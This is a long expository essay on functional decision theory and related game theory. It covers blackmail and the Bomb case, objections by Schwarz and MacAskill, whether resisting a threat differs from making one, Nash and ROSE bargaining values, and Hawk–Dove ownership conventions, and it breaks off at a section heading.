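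FDT's advice also depends on *why* a blackmailer's choice of victims matches their policies. Suppose he writes to people from Ann's home town because he has heard that people there usually pay. Payers will then get more letters than refusers, but what he has heard about the town doesn't depend on the output of Ann's procedure. The philosopher Will MacAskill raised this problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using Newcomb's Problem, in which a player does well if the predictor expects her to leave $1,000 behind. A predictor might do better than chance just by knowing that Scots tend to leave the money and the English tend to take it. FDT seems to treat this as a mere correlation, like the gene in Topper's smoking example, and so gives the same advice as CDT. MacAskill thought that most realistic predictors would be of this kind, which would leave FDT with little of its original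 appeal. Abram Demski, who has written on updateless decision theory, suggested that FDT's defenders could accept this result. If they do, they must also accept that an FDT agent should pay a blackmailer who chooses victims by their home town.

Ann may not know which kind of blackmailer she faces. Suppose there is a 99.95% chance that the blackmailer is a perfect predictor and a 0.05% chance that the blackmailer threatens everybody. Then e is 0.05% and g is 1. Refusing costs $500 on average and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing. But if Ann is a refuser and gets a letter, she can infer that it came from the indiscriminate kind, because a perfect predictor would have left her alone. Paying would now save her $999,000. If the two kinds used different notepaper, she could have a policy of paying the indiscriminate kind and refusing the predictor. If their letters look the same,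 her policy must treat them the same way, and FDT recommends refusing even though she knows that being a refuser did not prevent the threat.

### Once the letter has arrived

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin the victim and will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how victims will respond, but not infallible. The victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again, so refusing won't deter future blackmail. Schwarz thought it obvious that the victim should pay. FDT recommends refusing because someone who refuses would probably not have received the demand, but the victim has already received it and can no longer avoid it.

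A reader replied in 2022 that FDT would advise paying if the demand was small enough given the blackmailer's error rate. Schwarz agreed that it might, but said one can always imagine a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to advise refusing. With a demand of $1 and damage of $1,000,000, this blackmailer would have to target fewer than one refuser in a million. The reader was right about the threshold, but Schwarz's objection still holds because it requires only one case where the error rate is below that threshold.

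If a blackmailer wrongly targets nine of 10,000 refusers, those nine lose $9 million between them, while 10,000 payers would lose $10 million. Schwarz objects that each of the nine could save $999,000 by paying, without causing anyone to send letters to the other 9,991. A defender of FDT answers that the nine have no reason to pay that the others would lack if they got a letter. The blackmailer left the others alone because she correctly predicted that they would refuse in that situation. If the decision procedure they all share led the nine to pay, it would lead everyone to pay, and all 10,000 would get letters.

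Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly by arguing that agents who follow it end up with more utility. Schwarz replied that this depends on which people are compared. Payers do much better than refusers once a demand has been made, but refusers may do better across the whole population because they face fewer demands. He allowed that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime would care about the second comparison. As a test of rational choice, however, he preferred to ask which theory does better across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He admitted that he could not prove this was the right test, and thought that neither side could establish its verdict on blackmail from premises the other would accept.

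Some of FDT's defenders deny that the victim can take the arrival of the letter for granted. A LessWrong user, whose argument came up in the discussion under Schwarz's review, argued that the blackmailer has to consider what Ann would do with a letter before deciding whether to send one. The Ann who is wondering whether to pay might therefore exist only in the blackmailer's imagination. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself. His answer seems right if the blackmailer works from a few notes about Ann's character, because predicting her from notes doesn't create a second Ann who wonders whether to pay. It is less decisive if the blackmailer runs a perfect simulation of her.

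Schwarz also argued that FDT can make an agent's life worse because it considers more than the effects of her own dispositions. In his example, a man who knows that having children would make him miserable is deciding whether to have them. He has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children. Several readers objected that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence had also depended on such a choice, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some evidence that his father's choice was the same. The exchange did not settle what FDT advises when an agent is unsure whose choices depend on the same procedure as its own.

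Schwarz suggested that changing what an agent wants could also protect it from blackmail. If Ann is so proud that giving in would feel worse to her than losing $999,000, refusing is her best act even under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. A reader objected that this blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy for reaching them. A proud Ann would also refuse the man with the telephone directory, although FDT recommends paying him.

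### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection involves no malice and has higher stakes than the blackmail case. Ann, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who made one mistake in every trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in the left box only because she expected Ann to take the right one. She left a note stating this prediction.

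CDT and EDT recommend that Ann pay the $100, while FDT recommends that she take the left box even though she sees a bomb in it. If that is her policy, the predictor will almost certainly foresee it and leave the box empty, which saves her $100. The policy also carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. FDT therefore favours the left box unless dying this way is worse for Ann than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

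MacAskill thought this violates a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, which he believed any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the one that brings the most utility. Ann can see the bomb and knows what it will do.

Bomb has the same structure as mechanical blackmail. The $100 corresponds to the demand, the bomb to the program, and the predictor's error rate to e. Anyone who agrees with FDT about the nine unlucky refusers therefore can't dismiss Bomb as an anomaly. They could still doubt that anyone could have good evidence for such a low error rate, but that isn't an objection to the principle.

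A reader of MacAskill's post noticed that the case doesn't specify what the predictor imagined Ann seeing. If the predictor asked what Ann would do on seeing an *empty* left box, she can adopt a policy of taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. An updateless agent who saw the bomb would then take the right box and live. FDT gives the disturbing advice, to take the left box with the bomb in it, only if the predictor asked what Ann would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the case to specify that the predictor asked this.

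Demski replied to MacAskill that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. The description of Bomb includes an error rate, so it implies many other cases in which the predictor was right. Demski held that one should judge a policy by its expected utility over all the cases, using the probabilities from before Ann looked in the box. By that standard, taking the left box is the best policy, and the Ann who burns is extraordinarily unlucky.

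MacAskill objected that judging choices by earlier beliefs would make an agent ignore what it has learned. If someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tried both and preferred hummus, the objection goes, they would still have to order avocado because it looked better beforehand. Demski answered that a policy can depend on what the agent learns. The policy "order whichever I turn out to like" looks better beforehand than "order avocado whatever happens", so an updateless agent orders hummus. Updating on evidence and following the best policy usually lead to the same act, but they differ when something in the world has already responded to what the agent would do on seeing that evidence.

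*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence of the theory from August 2025, centres on this response. It argues that if the prediction and the choice both depend on the same procedure, the agent in Newcomb's Problem has to leave the $1,000 behind. This is persuasive for someone who hasn't yet seen what the predictor did. But Ann *has* seen the bomb, and her reason to disregard it is Demski's standard, not the dependence itself. She could accept the dependence and still hold that an agent should judge its acts by what it now knows.

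### Refusal as a commitment

MacAskill proposed using CDT to judge acts and characters separately. On this view, Ann should be the kind of person who refuses blackmailers if such people fare better, but refusing would still be irrational. Parfit said much the same about the man who took the drug.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, published in July 2026, goes further towards FDT. Everyone agrees that Ann should bind herself to refuse if she gets the chance before the blackmailer makes a prediction, and the post starts from there. She can't foresee every such occasion, so the post recommends a single general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Someone who keeps this commitment will act like an FDT agent, without having to claim that refusing is the rational act on the day. In Bomb, such a person weeps and hesitates,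 but finally takes the left box out of loyalty to her past self. The post leaves open the empirical question of whether a human could go through with it.

On this reading, Ann and Schwarz can agree that she was right to commit herself and that paying would now be better for her. They disagree only about whether a past commitment is a reason to act, as Gauthier and Lewis did.

Another difference from FDT is that the commitment takes effect only once Ann makes it. If she makes it today, it can't influence a blackmailer who studied her last year and correctly concluded that she would pay. The post's answer is that practically nobody has been predicting people closely enough for this to matter.

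### How much of the theory is formal?

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their rule as an equation. An FDT agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Here V is utility, P is the agent's probabilities, x is what it has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" means that the agent sets the output of its procedure to *a* and updates everything downstream of it in the graph. The equation for CDT replaces the procedure's output with the physical act and takes x as known.

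In the blackmail case, the graph has an arrow from Ann's output to the blackmailer's decision. This arrow makes e differ from g. The arrow is an input to the equation, so the equation doesn't solve the open problem of how to find such arrows. Soares and Levinstein added that a full statement of FDT would need an account of when two algorithms are similar, and of what would follow if an algorithm gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

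Working out what would happen if Ann's procedure gave a different output is difficult, because the output of a fixed procedure on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, and a different output is impossible. Schwarz pointed out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from an impossible assumption. If Ann supposes that her procedure gives an output that it doesn't, she can derive both that the blackmailer wrote to her and that the blackmailer didn't. Schwarz also asked whether Ann should hold her procedure's answers to other problems fixed while she imagines a different answer to this one. If she shouldn't, FDT might recommend an act here because of its advantages in other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares regarded the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false.

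MacAskill doubted that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical object is running. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows one. The two calculators compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same thing if people in that country use it to mark positive numbers. He concluded that whether a predictor is running Ann's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the predictor's outputs. Demski thought that such problems also affect other decision theories, and that FDT was at least an attempt to address them.

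Demski considered updateless decision theory well defined for single-player games, but did not claim the same for games with several players or for uncertainty about mathematical facts. Bomb can be treated as a single-player game, and so can the mechanical blackmailer case, as long as the blackmailer is a fixed part of the environment with a known e and g. In 2022 Schwarz still described FDT as only a sketch, unlike CDT and EDT. According to the 2026 post on commitment, its general commitment needs a correct account of what depends on what, for example when an agent deals with someone similar but not identical to itself.

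Real blackmailers are usually like this. They reason somewhat like their victims, know a little about them, and make some of their choices for unrelated reasons. Once Ann has estimates of e and g, she can work out whether to refuse with simple arithmetic, but she has to rely on her own judgement of the blackmailer to make those estimates.

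## Can a decision rule tell resisting a threat from making one?

Ann's test for whether to pay the mechanical blackmailer uses two probabilities, plus the sizes of the demand and the damage. None of these inputs identifies her as the victim. That doesn't matter when everyone already agrees who the blackmailer is. But defenders of FDT often summarize its advice as refusing to give in to threats, and some also want to deter attackers by promising to retaliate. An attacker could call that promise a threat and refuse to give in to it. Unless the decision rule can distinguish resisting a threat from making one, each side can follow the same advice against the other.

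### The same game under two names

Suppose a robber carries explosives into a bank and announces that he will blow up the vault unless the staff hand over the money. Another bank has wired its own vault with explosives and announces that it will set them off if anyone robs it. Most people would call the robber's policy a threat and the bank's a deterrent. In both cases, the money is worth 10 to whoever ends up with it, and an explosion leaves each side with −20.

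| | Robber has the explosives | Bank has the explosives | Utility of the side with explosives | Utility of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Other side gives way** | Bank hands over the money | Robber stays away | 10 | 0 |
| **Other side stands firm, no explosion** | Bank keeps the money | Robber takes the money | 0 | 10 |
| **Other side stands firm, explosion** | Vault destroyed | Vault destroyed | −20 | −20 |

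Suppose also that the other side predicts with 99% accuracy whether the explosives would go off, and gives way only if it expects them to. A policy of using them is then worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and a policy of never using them is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. FDT therefore recommends that both the bank and the robber be ready to blow up the vault. CDT also treats the two alike. Once the other side has stood firm, 0 is better than −20, so neither a CDT bank nor a CDT robber would set off the explosives.

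The renaming argument is that if two problems match in their options, beliefs and utilities, and in what depends on what, a decision rule makes the same recommendation in both, whatever the parties are called.

The argument also applies to the side without explosives. A bank that commits to ignoring the robber's threat accepts an explosion that hurts both of them unless he backs down. A robber who commits to ignoring the wired vault does the same. Game theorists often count any declared policy of harming another party, at some cost to oneself, as a threat if its purpose is to make that party comply. By this definition, a commitment to ignore threats can itself be a threat, and so can announcing that one will reject any share of a windfall below half, if rejection leaves both people with nothing. Ann's policy of never swerving in Chicken is both a refusal to yield to Ben and a threat to crash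 into him.

We can also model the two sides as programs that read each other's code. If the robber's program threatens no matter what and the bank's program picks the best reply, the bank pays. If instead the bank's program refuses no matter what and the robber's picks the best reply, the robber makes no threat. In both cases the side that doesn't adapt wins, so each side has a reason to commit first. Decision theorists call this a commitment race.

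Real banks and robbers rarely face matching problems. A bank stays in one place for decades and can call the police, while a robber may never come back. These differences change the agents' beliefs and utilities, so the rule may recommend that the bank refuse and the robber back down. An agent may also care who owns the money, and then its utilities already favour one side. The renaming argument shows only that the rule itself adds no preference for the resister.

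Moving first doesn't identify the robber as the one making a threat. Without the explosives, the robber in the first town would have got nothing, and the bank in the second would have lost its money. Both results belong to the middle row of the table, so this comparison doesn't separate the two towns. But the bank had the money before anyone acted. Someone who takes that as the starting point can say that the armed robber makes the bank worse off than it was, while the wired bank only stops the robber from becoming better off.

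### Measuring a threat against a default

A starting point used in this way is called a default outcome. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, describes blackmail as a case in which the target of a proposal does worse than the default whether it complies or refuses, and the blackmailer prefers one of those two outcomes. In ordinary trade, the target does better by accepting the deal than it would by default.

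The mechanical blackmailer makes Ann choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. By default she would have lost nothing, so the demand is a threat. In an example from the discussion under the post, a child is drowning in a pond, and the only person who can help asks for $1,000 to pull him out. Suppose the child is Ann's, and losing him would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. That figure is absurdly low, but it makes her a and b the same as in the blackmail case. The rescuer is offering her a service if the child would drown by default, but blackmailing her if the default is to save him for free.

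The classification depends entirely on n, an outcome Ann knows she won't get. By the time she hears the demand, the default can no longer happen. One reader of the post proposed defining the default as what would have happened if the other party had never communicated. The post's author replied that the other party did communicate, as the result of some decision process, so we still have to work out what else would have been different. This resembles FDT's difficulty with supposing that a fixed procedure gives a different output.

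The post's own hypothesis is that people feel blackmailed when some part of the mind has worked out, by methods they can't inspect, that cooperating would be a mistake. "Blackmail" would then not name a feature of the decision problem, and "don't give in to blackmail" would not help a decision rule, since following that advice requires the answer the rule was supposed to find. It may still be good advice for people whose intuitions sort most cases correctly.

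### What normally happens, and what ought to happen

Philosophers who study coercion have looked for a default that doesn't depend on intuition. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most work since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) has explained coercion by how the victim's situation changes, which usually requires a baseline for comparison.

One of Nozick's baselines was the normal and expected course of events. On this baseline, a proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of an action worse for the target than they would normally be. The armed robber is making a threat, because people don't normally blow up vaults. The rescuer probably is too, because most people would pull a child out of a pond for free. Firefighters normally respond to fires, so they also count as threatening the city when they strike for higher pay.

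But an aggressor can change what is normal. If robbers have emptied the bank every Friday for a year, everyone expects a robbery on Friday, and a bank that wires its vault makes the robbers worse off than usual. Nozick recognised a similar problem with an owner who beats his slave every day and then proposes to skip one beating if the slave does a certain task. Compared with the normal course of events, this is an offer. Nozick called it a threat, because morally the owner should not be beating the slave at all.

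Nozick sometimes put what is normal ahead of morality, though. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts his example of a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and now demands some disagreeable task as well. Nozick assumed that morally the supplier should provide no drugs, so by the moral baseline the addict loses nothing by refusing. Yet he classed this proposal as a threat too, because the addict could normally get the dose for $20. To choose between the baselines, he used the course of events that the target prefers. This test doesn't help the bank on Friday, because its policy targets a robber, who prefers the course in which he takes the money.

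The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejected the normal baseline because it is unstable. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout, gives Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The merchant's customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer.

A purely moral baseline avoids these problems. The rescuer ought to save the child for nothing, so asking for $1,000 is a threat. The robber ought to leave the bank alone, so he can't complain that the wired vault deprives him of anything. A reader of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggested that people use "blackmail" for demands that someone pay for what he ought to have anyway. On that view, selling food to a starving family becomes extortion once the family is so poor that the seller ought to give it away.

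The moral baseline can also distinguish the police from a protection racket. Another reader pointed out that, by one definition based only on payoffs, punishing a criminal is a form of blackmail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion describes the traditional justification for treating the state differently. The state's penalties prevent private violence and make people keep their agreements, so people with no ties of affection or blood can cooperate and live in peace. This is a moral and political argument about what force is for. A decision rule could account for those benefits if the agent valued them, but it wouldn't produce the justification by itself.

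In the firefighters' case, each side accuses the other of endangering people. The moral baseline settles the dispute only for someone who already knows what wage the city owes and whether firefighters may withhold work that saves lives. The philosopher David Zimmerman raised a related difficulty about employers in *Coercive Wage Offers*. People ordinarily think coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. But if we have to decide who is in the wrong before we can call something coercion, then calling it coercion can't be a reason for thinking it wrong. An agent that resists only wrongful demands would face the same circularity if its only account of why they are wrong is that they are threats.

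### What the other side would do if it ignored its effect on you

Another default proposed in the discussion of the LessWrong post uses no moral premises. It is what the other party would do if it did not think you responded to incentives. The rescuer's demand is blackmail if he would have saved the child anyway and asks for money only because he expects Ann to pay. It is an offer of trade if he doesn't care about children and would otherwise have walked past.

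This default depends on how the other party's behaviour responds to the agent's own, which an FDT agent already needs to know. It also tends to agree with FDT's advice. If the rescuer would save the child once he saw that Ann wouldn't pay, being someone who doesn't pay has an advantage, but if he would walk past, she should pay. Someone who enjoys blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 to leave Ann's alone would count as a trader by this test. Calling him a trader sounds wrong, but refusing him wouldn't protect the car, just as refusing to pay wouldn't stop the boulder.

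The test has trouble with people who change themselves. If Ann pays only those who would have harmed her anyway, a blackmailer gains by becoming cruel enough to qualify. The reader who proposed the default saw this problem and answered that such a person would not have become cruel if he had not expected Ann to respond. She should therefore ask what he would have done before he had any reason to change. That may work, but she would have to know his history as well as his present character.

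Another objection was that "an agent that doesn't respond to incentives" is an incomplete description, because it doesn't specify what the agent does instead. In Chicken, for example, if Ben takes it as fixed that Ann will swerve, he goes straight and she gets −1. If he takes it as fixed that she will go straight, he swerves and she gets 5. Her default is therefore −1 or 5, depending on which unresponsive Ann he imagines. His going straight leaves her no worse off than a default of −1, but at least 6 worse off than a default of 5.

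Another reader observed that the firefighters and the city are playing a version of Chicken. If the default is that both sides take a soft line, each side's hard line counts as blackmail against the other. But that outcome isn't an equilibrium, since either side could gain by hardening its position, so the incentives alone give no reason to treat it as the default.

The bank and the robber show most clearly that this test, which relies on the decision problem alone, can't tell resisting a threat from making one. A robber who thought the bank never responded to incentives would leave his explosives at home, because they could gain him nothing. By default the bank would keep its money, so the test counts his demand as a threat. Likewise, a bank that thought robbers never responded to incentives would have no reason to wire its vault with explosives. By default the robber would take the money,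 so the test counts the wired vault as a threat against him. A thief who simply takes the money without bargaining makes no threat under this test, because he would take it even if he thought the bank never responded to incentives.

The post's author tried to bring the definition of blackmail closer still to decision theory. He or she proposed that you are facing blackmail when you wish the situation weren't happening and the right act is the one that makes it as improbable as possible, even if that act leaves you worse off now. This fits Ann's refusal to pay. A reader objected that it also fits a nuclear blackmailer, who commits himself to a ruinous war to make the victim's defiance less likely. The author answered that the blackmailer can still choose not to blackmail, and so can change how good the other outcomes are, whereas the victim can change only how probable they are. That may separate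 blackmailers from victims in simple cases, but a bank could also choose not to wire its vault, so this test classes the bank with the blackmailer.

### A default computed from payoffs

If no outside standard is available, perhaps the payoffs can supply the default. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) proposed a method for situations where threats can play a role, based only on how much the two people like or dislike the results of their possible strategies. Each player declares what it will do if negotiations fail, and these declarations together set the default. The players then cooperate and share the gain over it. In an earlier version, Nash (1950) derived the solution both from general properties that a solution should have and from a model of the negotiation.

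The calculation is short when the players can pay each other in money that both value equally. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, give the formula and credit it to Lloyd Shapley. Let s be the largest total payoff the two players can reach together. In a hypothetical contest, the first player tries to maximize its own payoff minus the second's, and the second tries to minimize that difference. Let d be the difference when both play as well as they can. The first player gets s/2 + d/2 and the second gets s/2 − d/2.

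In the Chicken table from the start of this subject, the largest total is 5 − 1 = 4. Ann's payoff minus Ben's is as follows.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0 | −6 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 6 | 0 |

Ann can keep the difference at 0 or above by going straight, and Ben can keep it at 0 or below in the same way. So d is 0 and each of them gets 2. In practice, one drives straight and gets 5, then pays 3 to the other, who loses 1 by swerving.

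Now suppose Ann still loses 100 in a crash but Ben loses only 10. The largest total is still 4, but the bottom right cell becomes −100 + 10 = −90. Going straight is now a very bad move for Ann in the contest, so she swerves, Ben goes straight, and d is −6. Ann gets 2 − 3 = −1 and Ben gets 2 + 3 = 5. Nash's method therefore favors whoever loses less in a crash, even if the difference is small. If Ann loses 100 and Ben loses 97, then d is −3, and they get 0.5 and 3.5. If Ben loses 94, he already gets the full 5.

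This is plausible as a forecast of how bargaining goes. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the method to many players and present the result as an estimate of a position's monetary value, including the bribes its holder could extract. In one of their examples, a large number of people can produce something only if a regulator approves. The regulator's position is worth about 25% of the output, though this doesn't imply that the regulator deserves a share. If a baseless refusal would expose the regulator to an expected punishment equal to half the lost output, the position's value falls to about 6% of the output.

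Kohlberg and Neyman also derive from their axioms that the players' names make no difference to the result, so a method of this kind can't favour the bank for being a bank. The method isn't quite free of norms, because they describe the sharing stage as following principles of fairness, and an equal division of the gain is one such principle. Comparing Ann's 100 with Ben's 10 also requires a common unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its decisions, so its decision rule can't be used to establish that a crash hurts it more than it hurts someone else.

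A bargaining theory can give threats a smaller role. Ray and Vohra (2024) study bargaining in which groups can threaten to break away. They treat what a group could get by leaving as a limit on the final agreement instead of as the point from which to measure gains. But the players in their solution still measure their gains from disagreement points, so it still needs a default.

### The ROSE value

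A series of LessWrong posts discussed the problem that Nash's method rewards people for being able to do harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the contest behind the payoffs, in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Suppose Ben also has a button in the original Chicken table that lowers Ann's utility by 20 and leaves his own unchanged. Pressing it lowers Ann's utility minus Ben's by 20 in every outcome, so d falls from 0 to −20. Ann's payoff drops from 2 to −8 and Ben's rises from 2 to 12, although he never presses the button.

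The next post in the series proposed the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. When two players can pay each other, one moves first and commits to a strategy. The other would choose the reply that gives it the most, so the first player can offer it just enough to choose the reply with the largest joint total instead, and keep the rest. The second player then offers to move to the best outcome overall, leaves the first player with what it could already secure, and takes anything left over. Each player's value is the average of what it gets by moving first and by moving second.

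If Ann moves first in Chicken, she goes straight. Ben's best reply is to swerve, which gives him −1 and her 5, and also gives the largest total. If Ben moves first, the payoffs are reversed. Each of them averages 2 across the two orders.

When Ben loses only 10 in a crash, he would still rather lose 1, so Ann still gets 5 by moving first. The ROSE value therefore stays at 2 each, whereas Nash's method gave −1 and 5. The button doesn't let Ben extract more from Ann either, because pressing it subtracts 20 from both the joint total and what she could get by ignoring him.

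The proposal reaches this result partly by assumption. Its author required that buttons of this kind make no difference, because responding to them would encourage people to build them. For the special case where one player can only pay, the author proved that only the ROSE value has this property along with four others, but had no equally satisfying proof for two players who can both act. The method also assumes that each order of moves is equally likely, and that whoever moves second gives the best reply without trying to bind itself. The second assumption excludes the case where both sides refuse to adapt, which is the difficult one for agents that don't give in to threats.

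The protection also fails when the harm depends on what the target does. Suppose Ann can use a field in a way that is worth 10 to her and nothing to Ben, or in a way that is worth 8 to Ben and nothing to her. Without any threats, the ROSE value gives her 10 and him 0. Now suppose Ben acquires a device that lowers her payoff by 20 if she uses the field for herself and does nothing otherwise. If he moves first, she pays him 8 to switch the device off and keeps 2. If she moves first, she still gets 10. On average she gets 6 and he gets 4. A device that lowered her payoff by 2,000 would gain him no more, so he has a reason to build a device but little reason to make it more harmful.

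It isn't obvious that a good method would stop this. If Ben wants to steal Ann's gold, she needs a device that hurts him if he takes it and does nothing otherwise. A lock that injures burglars works this way, and so does criminal law. A method that ignored all conditional harm would make the wired bank's defense useless along with the robber's threat.

The ROSE value gives most people's answer in the drowning child case. The rescuer gains nothing by letting the child drown, so Ann owes him no more than the cost of his wet clothes. Nash's method would give him half of what the rescue is worth to her. But suppose a baker has a fresh loaf that he will throw away if Ann doesn't take it. Like the rescuer, he gains nothing by refusing, so the ROSE value gives him no more than a token payment. To get more, he would have to agree on a price before baking the loaf, while he could still save the cost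 of the flour. Most people think that the baker may charge for his loaf and that the rescuer should not charge for the child's life, but any method that uses only payoffs has to treat them alike if their payoffs match.

The default based on ignoring incentives draws most directly on what a decision rule already uses, but it counts the wired vault as a threat. Any decision rule can use the normal course of events as evidence of what others will do, but using it as the baseline for measuring harm is a further choice, which favours whoever has made aggression routine. Nash's method and the ROSE value add principles for sharing gains. Only the moral baseline reliably distinguishes the bank's resistance from the robber's threat, because it assumes that the money belongs to the bank.

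An FDT agent with good enough estimates of how others respond to it doesn't need to distinguish resisting a threat from making one, but some of the people it refuses to yield to will be defending what is theirs.

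## Can a policy of fighting be limited to particular opponents?

An FDT agent that relies on its estimates of how other parties respond to firmness will fight some of them and give way to the rest. It might also limit its firmness by a simple label, such as fighting to keep what it holds but never to take what others hold. The worry with either limit is that an agent that gives way once in public may then face demands from everybody.

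### Choosing opponents by how they respond

A nation can apply Gauthier's inequality from the nuclear case to each opponent separately. As before, p is the chance of an attack without a policy of retaliating, q is the chance with one, and x is the score for an attack that the nation doesn't answer. The policy is worth having when the share of attacks it prevents, (p − q)/p, is larger than x.

| Opponent | p | q | x | Share of attacks prevented | Score with policy | Score without policy | Better choice |
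|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Deterrable** | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.65 | Commit |
| **Undeterrable** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.65 | Don't commit |
| **Strong, but yielding is tolerable** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.7 | 0.8 | Don't commit |
| **Provoked by firmness** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −100% | 0.8 | 0.93 | Don't commit |

The undeterrable opponent attacks just as often whatever the nation plans to do, perhaps because its leaders don't believe threats or have nothing left to lose. Against such an opponent, the policy adds retaliation without preventing any attacks. The strong opponent has less to fear, so the policy prevents only two attacks in five. If x were 0.3, that would still justify the policy, since the nation would score 0.7 with it and 0.65 without it. But this opponent takes little from those who yield, so x is 0.6 and the nation does better by yielding.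 The last opponent is like the frightened rival in the nuclear case, and attacks twice as often when it sees preparations for retaliation.

The table doesn't record whether an opponent is a dictatorship, an old enemy or a former ally. If two countries have the same p, q and x, the calculation gives the same result for both. A country can also move from one row to another. For example, a new government that takes threats seriously may make an undeterrable opponent deterrable, even though the border and the old grievances stay the same.

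Gauthier's theory of cooperation selects people in a similar way. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* that it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because this brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with them. Whether people qualify depends on their disposition, not on their nationality or family.

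To sort opponents this way, the nation has to know p and q, and it can't observe either directly. It sees whether an attack came, but not how often attacks would have come under the other policy. A label, such as who was there first, is much easier to observe.

### Choosing opponents by a label

Biologists studied such labels in animals that compete for territory. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) recalled that he and George Price had proposed applying game theory to animals in 1973. The standard game in this work is Hawk–Dove, a version of Chicken. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C through injury, so each expects (V − C)/2. With V = 2 and C = 4, the animal on the left gets these payoffs.

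| | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

A Hawk does better than a Dove when most opponents are Doves and worse when most are Hawks, so the population settles where animals play Hawk half the time. A Hawk then expects 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and a Dove expects 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A quarter of all meetings are between two Hawks and end in a fight.

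Now suppose one of the animals was there first and both can tell which. Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker added a strategy called bourgeois, which plays Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. If every animal follows it, there are no fights. An animal gets 2 as an owner and 0 as an intruder. If it is in each position half the time, it averages 1, twice what it would get in the mixed population.

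No other strategy does as well in a bourgeois population. An animal that always plays Hawk gets 2 as an owner and −1 as an intruder, which averages 0.5. One that always plays Dove gets 1 as an owner and 0 as an intruder, which also averages 0.5. Biologists call such a strategy evolutionarily stable, meaning that once nearly every animal follows it, natural selection removes the alternatives.

But the opposite rule is stable too. Suppose all the animals fight as intruders and give way as owners. They also average 1, and a lone bourgeois animal among them averages 0, because it fights the intruders when it is an owner and shares with the owners when it is an intruder. The University of Helsinki's course notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) call this the paradoxical strategy and find both rules stable whenever the harm from a fight exceeds the value of the prize. Kokko, López-Sepulcre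 and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, noted that any other easily observed difference could settle the contest as well as ownership does, such as which animal is facing the sun, with that animal giving way.

The game therefore permits a label but doesn't determine which one. The same is true for an agent that calculates. If Ann lives among people who follow the bourgeois rule and won't adapt to her, she should follow it too, because as an intruder she gets 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting. If they follow the paradoxical rule, she should follow that instead.

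Ann may still wish they had a different rule. If she is the owner in only one meeting out of five, she averages 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 under the bourgeois rule but would average 1.6 under the paradoxical rule. If she defies the bourgeois rule on her own and always fights, however, she averages 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. So people can have good reason to keep to a convention that puts them at a disadvantage.

If the bank and the robber in the earlier example both followed the bourgeois rule and deferred to whoever had the money first, the bank would keep its money and nobody would blow up the vault. This shared habit can favour the bank even though their payoffs couldn't.

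The label also has to pick out just one of the parties. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith described a Californian butterfly whose males occupy hilltops and wait there for females. The researcher who studied them gave two males the same hilltop on different days of the week, so that both were owners. If two such owners meet and both follow the bourgeois rule, both play Hawk, and each has an expected payoff of −1.

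### The speckled wood butterfly

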